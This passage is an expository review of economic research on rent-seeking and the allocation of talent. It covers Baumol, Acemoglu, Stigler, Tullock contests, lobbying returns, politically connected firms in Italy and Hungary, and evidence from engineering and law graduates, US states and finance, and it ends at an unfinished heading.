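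Growth can encourage rent-seeking. *Technological Progress and Rent Seeking* (Glode and Ordoñez, 2022) models firms that divide their resources between creating wealth and taking it from others. When technology improves across an industry or an economy, these firms shift disproportionately towards taking, even if the improvement raises productivity far more in creating. The paper's examples of taking include suing wealthy defendants and charging unsophisticated customers more, which may well pay better when the targets are richer. Mehlum's predators, by contrast, can each extort only one firm, so they have less scope to expand as the economy grows.

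### Votes, esteem and the evidence

Acemoglu argues that rent-seekers also protect their payoffs through politics. Suppose a country votes on whether to expand its police force to catch customs officers who take bribes. A larger force would make rent-seeking less attractive to later generations, and the country would gain unless the force cost too much. But people who have already chosen rent-seeking would lose. In a simple majority vote, the proposal passes if fewer than half the people are rent-seekers and fails if more than half are, so in the earlier example, the country that most needs the larger force would vote against it.

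Rent-seekers are rarely a majority, but a small group can block a reform through lobbying and political connections. Acemoglu assumes only that a reform is less likely to pass the more rent-seekers it would hurt. He acknowledges that the argument has a gap, because existing rent-seekers earn more when they have fewer competitors and would welcome a rule that kept newcomers out but spared them. He thinks such rules are generally difficult to design. But a government can stop creating posts and let current holders stay until they retire. That reform could win rent-seekers' votes and reduce rent-seeking in the next generation.

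Baumol counted social standing among the payoffs to an activity, and Acemoglu claims that standing also depends on how common the activity is. Young people learn what to admire from those around them and compare themselves with people they know. In a country full of rent-seekers, many of those people will be rent-seekers, so the activity will carry less stigma. Someone who can no longer change careers may also come to respect the one they chose, because thinking their own work wrong causes discomfort, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance. Baumol suggested that high-ranking Romans avoided trade because it was disreputable. If Acemoglu is right, their avoidance may also have helped make it disreputable.

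His example comes from the historian Henri Pirenne, who argued that the arrival of Islam in the Mediterranean in the eighth century stopped most trade there. Merchants, who had been fairly well respected, largely disappeared from western Europe, and attitudes towards them turned hostile and stayed so until the eleventh century. Naples, Amalfi, Bari and Venice went on trading through the Byzantine Empire, and people there did not turn against merchants, despite pressure from the Pope. In the twelfth century Europeans regained control of the sea. Trade and towns revived, and merchants gradually recovered their standing.

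This supports only one link in Acemoglu's argument. The loss of the sea routes made trade less profitable, and people left it, as Baumol would have predicted. Only the later fall in merchants' standing is evidence that esteem follows what people do for a living. But the Church became dominant in the same period and may have lowered merchants' standing by itself. The Italian towns are some evidence against this, since they resisted papal pressure while they kept trading, but respect for merchants may be part of the reason they kept trading. Acemoglu himself asks whether the order of events shows what caused what, and historians have long disputed Pirenne's account of the collapse of trade.

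Acemoglu admits that nearly the same observations would fit either his theory or Baumol's. If many people in a country seek government posts and officials are rich and admired, Baumol can say that the payoffs attracted the people, and Acemoglu can add that the people helped create the payoffs. Both agree that payoffs direct effort, but they differ over whether payoffs can shift permanently without a change in the rules.

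Acemoglu proposes separating the two accounts by finding episodes in which the division of people between careers changed for an outside reason, and checking whether payoffs and attitudes then followed. Suppose an epidemic killed most of a country's tax collectors but left its laws unchanged. If the rules alone set the payoffs, newcomers should fill the vacancies until the old division returned. If Acemoglu is right and the share of rent-seekers has fallen below the tipping point, production should keep paying better than rent-seeking, and the vacancies should stay empty. A large reform that a later government repealed would be a similar test, because under his theory the reform's effects could outlast the repeal.

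The German and Chinese studies cannot show whether rent-seeking sustains itself, because both began with a lasting change in payoffs, when princes closed monasteries and the Chinese court abolished the examinations. A clean test will be hard to find. For example, an epidemic that killed tax collectors would also kill farmers and raise wages, which would change the payoffs directly.

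## Effort spent on changing the rules

In Acemoglu's model, rent-seekers could vote down a larger police force. People who dislike a rule can also use politics to change it, or they can look for a way round it. *The interaction of entrepreneurship and institutions* (Henrekson and Sanandaji, 2011) classifies enterprise by whether people abide by the rules, evade them or alter them. A developer who faces a height limit of five storeys can abide by it and build five, evade it by passing off a sixth as a roof garden, or alter it by persuading the council to raise the limit.

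| | Abiding by the rules | Evading them | Altering them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productive | Starting a business under existing law | Using a new kind of contract to avoid stifling labour rules | Organising a new local public service |
| Unproductive or destructive | Suing competitors for a share of their profit | Bribing an official to obtain a contract | Lobbying for a regulation that protects an industry |

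These examples from Henrekson and Sanandaji include harmful ways of obeying the law and useful ways of evading it. They also include productive work in politics, whereas Baumol looked for productive enterprise only in business. Elert and Henrekson (2021), in *Entrepreneurship prompts institutional change in developing economies*, add that all three responses can affect the rules. Even people who obey the law can affect them unintentionally. For example, the businesses that built the internet changed what copyright law could achieve before any legislature amended it.

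### Getting round a rule

In *Evasive Entrepreneurship*, Elert and Henrekson (2016) define the term as business people's use of an innovation to exploit a contradiction in the law. A street trader who ignores the licensing rules just as his neighbours do is also evading rules, but he doesn't fit this definition because he isn't doing anything new.

Some contradictions in the rules are gaps in what they cover. In 1984 Sweden had a stock market monopoly, but its law did not count stock options as financial instruments. Olof Stenhammar noticed this and opened an options exchange. In other cases, it is unclear which rules apply. A New York taxi needed a medallion that could cost more than a million dollars, but Uber's chief executive often said that Uber was a technology company, so the taxi rules should not apply to it.

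The authorities may also be unable or unwilling to enforce a rule. In 1978 the farmers of a poor village in Anhui, China, secretly divided their collective land among households. This was illegal, but reform-minded local officials let it continue. The next year the village grew as much grain as in the previous five years combined. Some of the increase may have been recovery from bad harvests, since China had repeated food crises before 1978, but a fivefold increase is hard to explain by recovery alone.

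Widespread evasion can lead a government to loosen its rules or to tighten them. In 1981 China allowed private firms with at most two employees and five apprentices. By the end of 1986 an official survey found that many firms had grown past the limit, and reforms in 1987 and 1988 made them legal. Thirty years earlier, evasion had led to stricter rules. The new Communist government had left private producers in business but controlled their orders and supplies, so they put their effort into winning orders and escaping controls. Bribery and tax evasion followed, and the government blamed private enterprise and nationalised it faster.

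People who evade a rule may want it to stay in place. A tax adviser with a scheme for avoiding a tax would lose her clients if the government abolished it, and a firm that has found a way round a licence benefits when its competitors still have to buy one. Elert and Henrekson point out that some lobbyists may try to get a loophole written into a new law to use later. To the public, this would look like a failed attempt to stop the law.

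### Buying a different payoff structure

People who evade a rule may still pay a penalty or spend money avoiding one. If they can change the rule, they can change what it costs them. In the earlier example, an engineer could earn 80 from a useful project or 100 from a lawsuit, and a court fee of 25 made the project pay better. Suppose 1,000 engineers face the same choice and can campaign to abolish the fee. Abolition would be worth 20 to each of them, or 20,000 in total. If the campaign costs 5,000, each engineer contributes 5, sues and ends up with 95 instead of 80.

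The fee therefore directs the engineers' effort only if abolishing it would cost them more than 20,000. A higher fee would not help. A fee of 50 would make suing even less attractive, but abolishing it would still be worth only 20 to each engineer, and the campaign might cost the same. For the fee to work, the government has to set it high enough and make it hard to repeal.

Baumol's theory can partly explain efforts to change the rules. The cost of a campaign depends on other rules, such as those on how a legislature votes and who may pay for elections, so payoffs influence how much people lobby, just as they influence how much people sue. Henrekson and Sanandaji take roughly this view. But people can sometimes change those other rules too. Henrekson and Sanandaji describe how Silvio Berlusconi got round Italy's public monopoly on national television by having local stations broadcast the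 same programmes simultaneously. He then used his media companies to enter politics, changed the election laws and, by their account, used his power largely to help his own businesses and shield himself from legal action.

Rules must ultimately rest on something that nobody can buy cheaply, and one candidate is the habit of obeying them. Henrekson and Sanandaji cite the argument that Americans strengthened their constitution by following it for generations, while similar constitutions in Latin America lost respect with each violation. If this is right, a country's most important protection against people who would rewrite its rules depends partly on habit, which is much harder to legislate than a fee.

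Political effort also gets weaker feedback than business does. A firm that makes something nobody wants loses money, but a politician who makes a country poorer may stay in office for decades. Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore, Fidel Castro in Cuba and Robert Mugabe in Zimbabwe all stayed in power for a long time. Henrekson and Sanandaji credit Lee with institutions that helped make Singapore one of the richest countries in the world, and blame Mugabe for turning a fairly productive economy into one where it was easier to get rich by seizing a farm than by running one.

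Theories based on payoffs have difficulty explaining these cases. If long tenure rewarded both Lee and Mugabe, it cannot explain why they governed so differently. Henrekson and Sanandaji admit they cannot explain why Lee or China's Deng Xiaoping began their reforms, and treat those decisions as given. Their theory better explains what happened next. Once Deng had allowed some private business, more of the Chinese elite earned their income from it and had a reason to support further reform.

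Sweden is Henrekson and Sanandaji's main example of a political system that repeatedly produced useful changes in the rules. After the Second World War its taxes favoured large established companies over new ones, and nearly all of its 50 largest firms in 2000 had existed before 1970. Henrekson and Sanandaji see little sign that ambitious Swedes turned to rent-seeking as business became less attractive. Many helped design the welfare state instead. When its costs became clear in the late 1980s, the government reformed taxes, pensions, finance and labour rules, which made starting a firm more attractive again. Baumol could reply that rent-seeking must have offered poor rewards in Sweden as well. If so, the reason was probably the quality of Swedish politics more than any single law.

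### Why the losers seldom fight back

The engineers in the example won their campaign even though they gain only 20,000 from abolishing the fee, while everyone else loses 170,000. Each project the engineers abandon would have given other people 70, and each lawsuit takes another 100 from them. Together, those people could easily have outspent the engineers, but if a million people share the loss, each loses only 0.17, too little to justify the time it takes to read about the bill.

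In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler used this imbalance to explain why so many regulations seemed to benefit the industries they covered. He treated regulation as something that industries demand and politicians supply. The state can compel people to do things, which no firm can, and it can use this power to subsidize an industry, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes or fix prices. In return, the industry can offer politicians the votes and money they need to stay in office. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. Stigler went further and argued that industries usually obtain the regulation in the first place, so regulators may serve them from the start.

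Stigler's examples included American airlines and road haulage. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airline to start since its creation in 1938. In the 1930s Texas and Louisiana set a load limit of 7,000 pounds for lorries that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, but allowed 14,000 pounds for lorries that served only one. It is hard to see how road safety could explain the difference. Stigler also found that states tended to set higher weight limits where farmers owned many lorries, and where the railways specialised in long journeys on which lorries were not much of a threat. This is only an association, but safety alone would not obviously predict it.

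Concentrated interests have an advantage in contests over regulation, but they do not always win. Stigler's theory does not easily explain why Congress later opened the airlines to competition in 1978 and road haulage in 1980, since both industries had a great deal to lose and passengers and shippers were as dispersed as ever. Firms also fight many regulations, such as limits on pollution, which suggests that they don't always control the regulation politicians supply.

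### How much rivals spend on a prize

In 1980, Tullock published the standard model of how firms compete for the same privilege. Each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total that all the firms spend, as in a raffle where every ticket has the same price.

Suppose a licence is worth 100 and two identical firms want it. If one spends 25, the other also does best by spending 25, which gives it an even chance of winning and an expected profit of 25. Spending 30 would raise its chance to about 54.5 per cent but reduce its expected profit to 24.5. Spending 20 would reduce its expected profit to about 24.4.

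More generally, a firm that spends x while its rivals together spend Y expects to make

100x ÷ (x + Y) − x

A firm competing for a prize of 100 should keep spending until the last unit of money adds exactly one unit to its expected winnings. This happens when 100Y ÷ (x + Y)² = 1, where x is the firm's spending and Y is its rivals' total spending. With n identical firms, Y is (n − 1)x, so each firm spends 100(n − 1)/n².

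| Number of rivals | Each spends | Total spent | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 |

Each firm spends less as the number of rivals grows, but total spending rises towards the value of the prize. Posner's assumption that competition uses up the whole rent is therefore the limiting case of a contest with many equal rivals.

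The total is much lower if one of the rivals has an advantage. Suppose two firms compete and the minister's brother owns one of them, so each unit it spends counts as much as four of its rival's. Each firm then does best by spending 16. The brother wins four times out of five and expects a profit of 64, while his rival expects 4. Together they waste 32 instead of 50. Favouritism therefore reduces the waste on the contest, but it also makes the privilege far more profitable for the favourite, which gives him a strong reason to press the minister for more privileges.

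### Why lobbying is so cheap

Firms seem to spend very little on seeking privileges compared with what the privileges are worth, although Tullock's model suggests they should spend a large part of that value. *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) examines a tax holiday, passed by the US Congress in 2004, that let companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25 per cent instead of 35 per cent. The study used audited tax disclosures to calculate each company's savings and compared them with records of its lobbying spending. It found that 93 firms had spent 282.7 million dollars on lobbying and saved 62.5 billion, a return of more than 220 dollars for each dollar spent.

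This figure compares lobbying spending with tax savings, but it does not show that the lobbying caused the savings. Congress might have passed some version of the tax holiday anyway. Hundreds of companies that had not lobbied also used it, so no single firm's saving depended on its own spending. The researchers also chose a campaign that succeeded. If only one such campaign in a hundred succeeds, a firm that backs them all can expect a good but not astonishing return of 2.20 dollars for each dollar it spends. The 220 dollars is also an average, and a firm that spent another million on lobbying would not have saved another 220 million in tax.

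Even so, the firms spent less than half of one per cent of what they gained, whereas two equal rivals in Tullock's contest spend 50 per cent. Stigler's argument offers a partial explanation, because the firms had no equal rival. The cost fell on taxpayers in general, and few of them would have hired a lobbyist to oppose it. According to Bartha's study of Hungarian profits, Tullock similarly thought that the voters who pay for a privilege often don't know enough about it to object.

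Bartha reviews other explanations besides firms' dislike of risk. One is that many privileges benefit a whole industry. If a tariff is worth 100 to an industry of 20 equal firms, each gains 5 and would prefer the other 19 to pay for the campaign. This would hold down spending to win tariffs and tax holidays, but not spending to win a contract that only one firm can get. The economist Randall Holcombe suggests that spending on contracts may also be low, because policymakers do best when they limit the competition for a privilege, leaving more for them and the winner to share.

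Some of the spending may also be missing from the records. Firms can pay for dinners and club memberships, hire an official's relatives, finance policy papers or put their own people into politics, and little of this has to appear in a register of lobbyists. Russell Sobel and Thomas Garrett tried to work around this by comparing American state capitals with other cities, and attributed the unusually large size of some industries in the capitals to rent-seeking. Roger Congleton points out that a single new policy can start several contests, first over the regulation, then over the government posts that control it and later over the revenue it raises. A count of lobbyists' fees would mostly cover the contest over the regulation.

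If firms hide most of their spending, the waste could be as large as Krueger feared. If they actually spend little, more of the harm comes from the bad rules they obtain.

### Firms that employ politicians

Employing a politician can take the place of lobbying. Local politicians in Italy can hold ordinary jobs while in office, and *Connecting to Power* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti, 2023) used this to identify politically connected firms. It combined social security records for Italian workers from 1993 to 2014 with firms' accounts, European patents, a register of local politicians and local election results.

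An industry's market leaders were much more likely than their competitors to employ a politician, and much less likely to innovate. Politically connected firms survived longer and grew faster in employment and revenue, but not in productivity. Industries with many connected firms had fewer signs of healthy competition, such as new firms entering and growing.

These patterns are only associations. A large firm has more employees, so it is more likely to employ a councillor by chance, and a leader may innovate less because it has already won its market. To get closer to cause and effect, Akcigit and colleagues compared firms that employed politicians from the winning and losing sides of very close elections. The winner of such an election is nearly a matter of luck, so the two groups of firms should otherwise be similar. The firms on the winning side then grew more in employment and revenue,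 but again not in productivity.

This is good evidence that connections to those in power make firms grow, but weaker evidence that they make firms stop innovating, because the close elections do not test why market leaders have fewer patents. The faster growth also may not come from favours that hurt the public. In the researchers' model, a connection helps a firm get past bureaucratic obstacles, which can raise output at first, much as a bribe can get round a bad rule. The damage comes later, because new firms are less willing to challenge a connected competitor.

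The Hungarian state has helped connected firms with much more than paperwork. Bartha (2026), in *Growth by Intervention*, studied construction, where the government greatly increased its spending after Viktor Orbán's party won the 2010 election. He identified 29 connected firms among the largest in the industry, using ownership records and published lists of business people close to the governing party. About two-thirds of these firms traced back to four people.

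| | 2008 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Connected firms among the ten largest | 0 | 6 |
| Connected firms' share of large firms' profits | 15.9% | 56.1% |
| Return on equity, connected firms | 24.2% | 41.8% |
| Return on equity, other large firms | 15.3% | 17.3% |

Exports made up less than 1 per cent of the connected firms' revenue in 2024, so the firms did not earn these profits by winning customers abroad. They also spent much of their money on buying other companies. Their fixed assets grew more than twentyfold between 2010 and 2024, but the share made up of buildings, machinery and other physical assets fell from 55 to 26 per cent. Output per hour worked in Hungarian construction was about the same in 2024 as in 2000. In Romania, where construction output grew slightly faster than in Hungary after 2010, output per hour rose by about half. But poor productivity growth is common in construction,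 so Hungary's record is not by itself evidence of favouritism.

Bartha describes his evidence as consistent with rent-seeking but does not claim to have shown cause. He labeled firms by their connections after 2010 and applied the same labels to 2008, so the zero in the table means that none of the ten largest firms in 2008 belonged to people who later became known as allies of the government. One of his sources was a list of such allies among Hungary's wealthiest business people. Allies whose firms failed would be less likely to appear on it, which makes connections look more profitable than they are. The connected firms were also more profitable than the others in 2008, before Orbán returned to power, so they may have been better managed. But the gap in return on equity later grew from about 9 percentage points to more than 24, and their management would have had to improve a great deal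 to explain that.

Bartha's comparison of whole sectors is weaker evidence, because it does not identify which firms had connections. In finance, the average firm's share of profits rose more than sixfold, but its return on assets fell slightly, from 4.5 to 4.2 per cent. The number of financial firms in the sample also fell by almost half. Having fewer, larger firms could raise the average share of profits without raising the return on assets. Government pressure on foreign banks may have caused the concentration, but the profit figures do not show that it did.

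Better evidence of how favouritism affects public contracts comes from the Czech Republic. Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus (2025), whose work Bartha describes, studied reforms that changed which contracts officials could award with little oversight. They compared contracts above and below the value at which stricter rules applied. The stricter rules changed the payoffs for ordinary bidders by lowering the final price the government paid, but they did not lower the price when a politically connected firm won the contract. Like the comparison across the old Chinese tax threshold, this comes closer to showing cause than the Hungarian figures do, although officials can bias the comparison by setting a contract's value just under the limit.

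## What modern data show about where talent goes

The Czech and Italian studies compared individual firms, but Baumol's theory is about whole economies. It claims that institutions steer talented people towards some careers and away from others, and that these people's choices affect how fast the economy grows. Each claim needs its own evidence. The German graduates' change of careers after the Reformation supports the first claim, but it doesn't show that anyone became richer as a result. A country might also grow faster because it has many engineers, which would support the second claim, but it might have them because its schools teach mathematics well rather than because of what its laws reward.

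Both claims are hard to test because no statistical office counts rent-seekers. Economists instead use proxies, which are available figures, such as the number of law students or patents, that should rise and fall with whatever they want to measure.

### Engineers, lawyers and growth

Murphy and colleagues tested their 1991 model with UNESCO figures on what university students studied in 1970. They used the share of students in engineering as a proxy for talent in production and the share in law as a proxy for talent in rent-seeking. They accepted that lawyers do different things in different countries but could find no better measures. In the average country, about 10 per cent of students were in engineering and 9 per cent in law.

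They then used regressions to estimate how growth in income per head between 1970 and 1985 varied with each share, holding certain other differences between countries constant. They ran the regressions on the 91 countries for which they had data, and again on only the 55 with at least 10,000 students, because small countries often send students abroad and probably have less reliable figures.

A coefficient of 0.054 in the table means a country with 10 percentage points more of its students in engineering grew about half a percentage point a year faster. The figure in brackets is the standard error, which measures how imprecise the estimate is. Researchers usually call an estimate statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error.

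| | All 91 countries | 55 countries with 10,000 or more students |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering, controlling only for income in 1960 | 0.054 (0.027) | 0.125 (0.037) |
| Law, controlling only for income in 1960 | −0.031 (0.025) | −0.065 (0.049) |
| Engineering, with further controls | −0.010 (0.023) | 0.054 (0.034) |
| Law, with further controls | −0.024 (0.020) | −0.078 (0.040) |

In a comparison that controls only for initial income, countries with more engineering students grew faster and those with more law students grew more slowly, though the difference for law students is too imprecise to rule out chance.

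When the regression also controls for private investment, primary school enrolment in 1960, government consumption, and the number of revolutions and coups, the engineering coefficient disappears in the full sample and falls by more than half in the smaller one. Murphy and colleagues remark that some countries "just do things right": those with many engineering students also tended to invest more, to have had more children in school, and to spend less on government consumption.

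It is unclear how much of the original coefficient the controls should remove. If engineers invent machines and firms invest more to buy them, holding investment constant hides part of what the engineers contributed. But if high investment attracts students into engineering, leaving it out credits engineers with growth they didn't cause. Investment and government consumption are averages for 1970 to 1985, so the influence could run in either direction. Primary schooling is a clearer case because it was measured in 1960, so the students of 1970 couldn't have affected it. In the full sample, the link with primary schooling accounts for 0.020 of the 0.054, so more than a third of the association reflects something that was already different about these countries.

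The law coefficient changes much less when the controls are added, which suggests that law students are not simply a sign of low investment or frequent coups. Murphy and colleagues call the −0.078 in the smaller sample significant, although it is slightly less than twice its standard error. The estimate is compatible with anything from almost no effect to one twice as large. Its size also depends on leaving out 36 countries, since the coefficient in the full sample is less than a third as large.

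Their conclusion that "Lawyers are indeed bad, and engineers good, for growth" is stronger than their results support. The law coefficient never quite reaches twice its standard error, and the engineering coefficient does so only before further controls are added. Elsewhere they are more careful, describing the importance of talent as one interpretation among others and saying that they do not know the underlying cause of these relationships. The regressions are weak evidence for the second claim. They hardly bear on the first, because they include no direct measure of what the rules reward.

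### Law or science

In *Institutions and Allocation of Talent*, Natkhov and Polishchuk examined the first claim with newer UNESCO data, asking whether students in countries with weaker institutions are more likely to choose law over science. Their sample covers 95 countries, and most of the graduation figures are from 2005 to 2009. They measured institutions mainly by a World Bank index of the rule of law, averaged over 2000 to 2005 to precede most of the graduations.

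| | Weaker rule of law | Stronger rule of law |
|---|---|---|
| Law graduates | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Science graduates | 6.8% | 9.7% |

Countries with a weaker rule of law are also poorer, and they might favour law because it costs less to teach than science. Natkhov and Polishchuk therefore controlled for income per head, the size of the service sector, university enrolment, oil reserves, population and ethnic divisions. With these controls, a rise of one standard deviation in the rule of law still went with a fall of 0.55 standard deviations, or about 4 percentage points, in the gap between the law and science shares.

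Career choices might also affect institutions, for example if a country with many lawyers writes different laws. Natkhov and Polishchuk therefore looked for an instrument, meaning something that affects institutions but has no other influence on what students choose. They used whether a country inherited English common law, which tends to go with better protection of property. The estimated effect of institutions became almost three times as large. They acknowledge that a country's legal tradition also affects how many lawyers it needs, but reply that this should work against their result, because common-law trials require more lawyers, yet only 3 per cent of graduates in common-law countries took law, compared with 7 per cent in civil-law countries. This reply is not fully convincing, because American lawyers, for instance, take a first degree in another subject before they study law, which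 lowers the share of law among all degrees.

Better evidence comes from 20 post-communist countries, which had similar universities and institutions until about 1990. Under communism, law schools were few and not very attractive, while engineering and science had prestige. The countries' institutions then diverged, and so did their students' choices. The link between those choices and the rule of law was over 60 per cent stronger in these countries than in the full sample. In both Poland and Ukraine, interest in law surged in the early 1990s as people filled the gap in legal training that communism had left. Law enrolment later subsided and science recovered in Poland, but this did not happen in Ukraine. Sixteen universities award law degrees in Poland, compared with hundreds of institutions in Ukraine.

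This comparison removes many, but not all, of the differences between countries such as Norway and Angola. Poland, for example, also joined the European Union in 2004 and traded more with Western Europe. With 20 countries and seven explanatory variables, a few unusual countries could also greatly affect the result.

Natkhov and Polishchuk also examined whether abler people respond more to institutions. In their model, a person weighs earnings against a taste for one kind of work, and talent multiplies the earnings but not the taste. Suppose rent-seeking pays 2 more than production for each unit of ability, and two people would each give up 5 to avoid rent-seeking. The person with an ability of 1 would earn only 2 more from rent-seeking and so stays in production, while the person with an ability of 4 would earn 8 more and so chooses rent-seeking. Weak institutions therefore attract the ablest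 people into rent-seeking. Unlike the 1991 model, this one does not require rent-seeking to be easier to scale up than production.

The study had no data on individual ability across countries, so it used national scores in school tests. Among 17 countries with weak institutions, law graduates made up 7.3 per cent of all graduates where pupils scored well and 2.9 per cent where they scored badly. Where institutions were strong, the gap was small and could have been due to chance. This fits the model, but the high scorers with weak institutions included Russia and Armenia, while the low scorers included Kenya and Tanzania. Russia and Armenia were also making up for decades with hardly any law schools, so their many law students may have little to do with ability. Russian exam results from 2010 are more direct evidence, since applicants to law schools scored higher than applicants in aviation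 and space technology. But able students may also prefer law in countries with good courts, and the Russian data include no such country for comparison.

Natkhov and Polishchuk also tested whether institutions help growth partly by directing talent. If so, adding the shares of law and science graduates to a growth regression should weaken the coefficient on institutions. In the full sample it fell only from 0.76 to 0.67, with a standard error of nearly 0.3, and neither share was significant. A change this small could easily be noise, although they write that it "proves" that some of the effect comes through talent.

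In the post-communist countries, the same step reduced the coefficient on institutions from 1.67 to 0.60, which was no longer significant. A larger share of law graduates was associated with much slower growth, while the share of science graduates made no detectable difference. But the growth rates cover 2000 to 2009, and most of the graduates finished in the second half of that period, so they could not have affected growth in the first half. The graduate shares may still approximate those of earlier years if the popularity of subjects changes slowly, but in Poland it changed within a decade.

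### American states

Comparing states within one country avoids some of these problems, since the states share a currency, a constitution and much of their law. Sobel (2008), in *Testing Baumol*, compared the 48 contiguous American states. He used five proxies for productive enterprise: venture capital per head, patents per head, growth in self-employment, the rate at which new establishments open, and the rate at which large new establishments open. For unproductive enterprise, he used three counts of political and lobbying organisations in the state capital and a measure of how badly the state's courts handle liability cases. He measured institutions with an index of economic freedom, which gives higher scores to states with smaller governments, lower taxes and less labour regulation.

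States with higher scores had more productive enterprise on all five measures, and four of the results were significant at the 5 per cent level. They also had better-rated courts. Sobel estimated that one more point on the index was associated with around 60 per cent fewer lobbying organisations and 32 dollars more venture capital per head, which averaged 82 dollars.

These effects are smaller than they look. Sobel describes a one-point difference as roughly the gap between the states ranked 35th and 15th, but his own list scores those states at 6.5 and 7.0, half a point apart. Moving from one to the other would therefore be associated with about 16 dollars more venture capital per person.

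Sobel also ranked the states on each measure and subtracted each state's average score for unproductive enterprise from its average for productive enterprise. This net score rises with economic freedom, which accounts for 27 per cent of the differences between states, so other causes may also matter. Washington had the second-highest net score of 48 states and North Dakota the lowest, although both scored 6.2 for economic freedom.

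The evidence on lobbying is the weakest part of the study. When Sobel compared state rankings without controls, economic freedom explained about 1 per cent of the variation in each lobbying count. A relation at least that strong would appear by chance about half the time. It became stronger only after he removed five states as outliers, and it was still not significant at the 5 per cent level. His main regressions do show a significant relation with all states included, so the result depends on the method.

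The counts may also be misleading. Sobel divided the number of organisations in each state capital by the state's population, and every capital probably has a few, however small the state. Two organisations come to 3 per million people in a state of 650,000 but only 0.2 per million in a state of 10 million. He controlled for population density but not for population. The two states with the most unproductive enterprise by his scores, Rhode Island and Montana, both have few people. The broadest of the three counts also includes some social service organisations, many of which presumably do little lobbying.

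His legal measure has a different weakness. It comes from a survey of more than 1,400 practising lawyers and companies' general counsels, which the US Chamber of Commerce helped produce. The Chamber lobbies for business, and company lawyers usually see liability law from the defendant's side. A state where injured workers can easily win compensation might get a poor rating even if most of their claims are sound.

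Some proxies for productive enterprise are doubtful too. Many people work for themselves only because they cannot find a job, and Minniti and colleagues cite research finding that most new firms neither innovate nor intend to grow. They also report that studies have found no consistent link between measures of entrepreneurship and economic growth. Baumol's distinction could explain this, since a count of entrepreneurs includes both productive and unproductive ones, but so could poor measurement.

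Sobel found that his combined enterprise score predicted state incomes better than economic freedom did, and concluded that good institutions make states rich by encouraging productive enterprise. But wealth can also attract enterprise, because investors put venture capital into places that already have rich customers and skilled workers. A rich state can also get a better institutional score for the same public services, because the index measures government spending as a percentage of the state's economy. If two states each spend 10 billion dollars, that is 20 percent of a 50 billion dollar economy but only 10 percent of a 100 billion dollar one. Sobel got similar results with institutional scores from several years earlier, but this does little to show that institutions came first if the same states were already rich then.

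### Finance

Philippon and Reshef (2012), in *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Finance Industry*, compared American finance with the rest of the private sector, excluding farming, from 1909 to 2006. Until 1933, the share of finance workers educated beyond high school was 17 percentage points higher than elsewhere, and finance paid over 50 per cent more on average. Both gaps shrank after the mid-1930s, and by 1980 average pay was about the same as in other industries. The gaps then widened, and by 2000 they were almost as large as in 1930.

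The decline followed the banking laws of the Depression, which capped interest rates and separated ordinary banks from investment banks. The recovery followed the removal of such rules in the 1980s and 1990s. Philippon and Reshef found the same link within individual parts of the industry, and concluded that tight regulation had left skilled people less scope to be creative. Computers cannot be the whole explanation, since finance in the 1920s had none and looked much like finance in the 1990s. Demand for skills also rose with new companies' need to raise money and with the risk of corporate default.

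This supports Baumol's claim that rules affect where skilled people work, but high pay may not have first attracted them to finance. Finance hired many more skilled workers during the 1980s, yet until 1990 it paid them no more than people with the same education earned elsewhere. The large premium came later, reaching 50 per cent by 2006. Deregulation may have created more jobs that suited educated people, who did not need extra pay to take them. Deregulation may also have happened partly because finance already employed people who were good at changing rules, as with the lending rules that American banks helped to loosen.

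Philippon and Reshef list three conditions for Baumol's worry about finance to be justified. Finance must attract highly talented people, regulation must be able to affect its demand for skills, and financial jobs must be less socially productive than other jobs. They believe their results support the first two conditions, and state that they have no evidence on the third. The evidence for the first is weaker than it looks, because education is an imperfect measure of talent and the Swedish test scores did not support that condition.

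The premium alone cannot show whether work in finance is productive. Philippon and Reshef calculate that the increased riskiness of pay in finance explains about half of the average premium. In a 2009 working paper, they had estimated that rents made up 30 to 50 per cent of the pay gap between finance and other industries. But a trader can receive a rent for work that helps everyone, or an ordinary wage for work that only takes money from pension funds.

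Judging whether too many people work in finance requires knowing its spillovers, the gains and losses that the work causes for people other than those who do it. In *Taxation and the Allocation of Talent*, Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl (2017) collected estimates of spillovers from earlier research. The estimates suggest that high-paying professions tend to harm others on balance, while low-paying ones tend to benefit them. In an earlier abstract, Lockwood and colleagues gave finance and law as examples of high-paying professions that harm others, and teaching and scientific research as examples of low-paying ones that benefit them.

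They used these estimates to study income tax. A tax reduces the difference in pay between careers, so how much people enjoy the work matters more to their choice. Suppose Farah could earn 150 at a hedge fund or 60 in medical research, and enjoys research enough to give up 70 for it. Without a tax she joins the fund, since 150 is more than 60 + 70. With a 40 per cent tax, she would keep 90 at the fund, while research would be worth 106 to her (36 in pay plus 70 in enjoyment), so she becomes a researcher.

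Whether this is an improvement depends on the spillovers. By leaving the fund, Farah gives up 90 in pre-tax pay and gains enjoyment worth 70 to her, a net loss of 20. Her tax payments only move money from her to the government.

| | Fund takes 30 from others | Fund adds 40 for others |
|---|---|---|
| Research: pay, enjoyment and a spillover of 50 | 180 | 180 |
| Fund: pay and spillover | 120 | 190 |
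| Gain to society if she chooses research | +60 | −10 |

The same tax leads to the same choice in both columns, but it does good in one and harm in the other.

Lockwood and colleagues calculate that the best income tax would have negative marginal rates on middle-class incomes, with the government adding to each extra dollar earned, and positive rates on the rich. The gains would be small, and far smaller than those from taxing or subsidising particular professions. That is plausible, because a surgeon and a speculator with the same income pay the same income tax. In the earlier abstract, the researchers estimated that President Reagan's tax cuts accounted for a fifth of the rise in top earners' share of pre-tax income, and that the cuts reduced output.

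All of this depends on the spillover estimates, which are "currently poorly measured", according to the same abstract. Lockwood and colleagues warn again in a 2015 draft that their results depend crucially on these estimates. A government would need even better information to tax particular professions, because it would have to know whether each profession helps or harms other people and by how much. The work shows how much the allocation of talent could matter to tax policy, but it cannot establish whether American finance employs too many able people.

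### Degrees, lawsuits and patents

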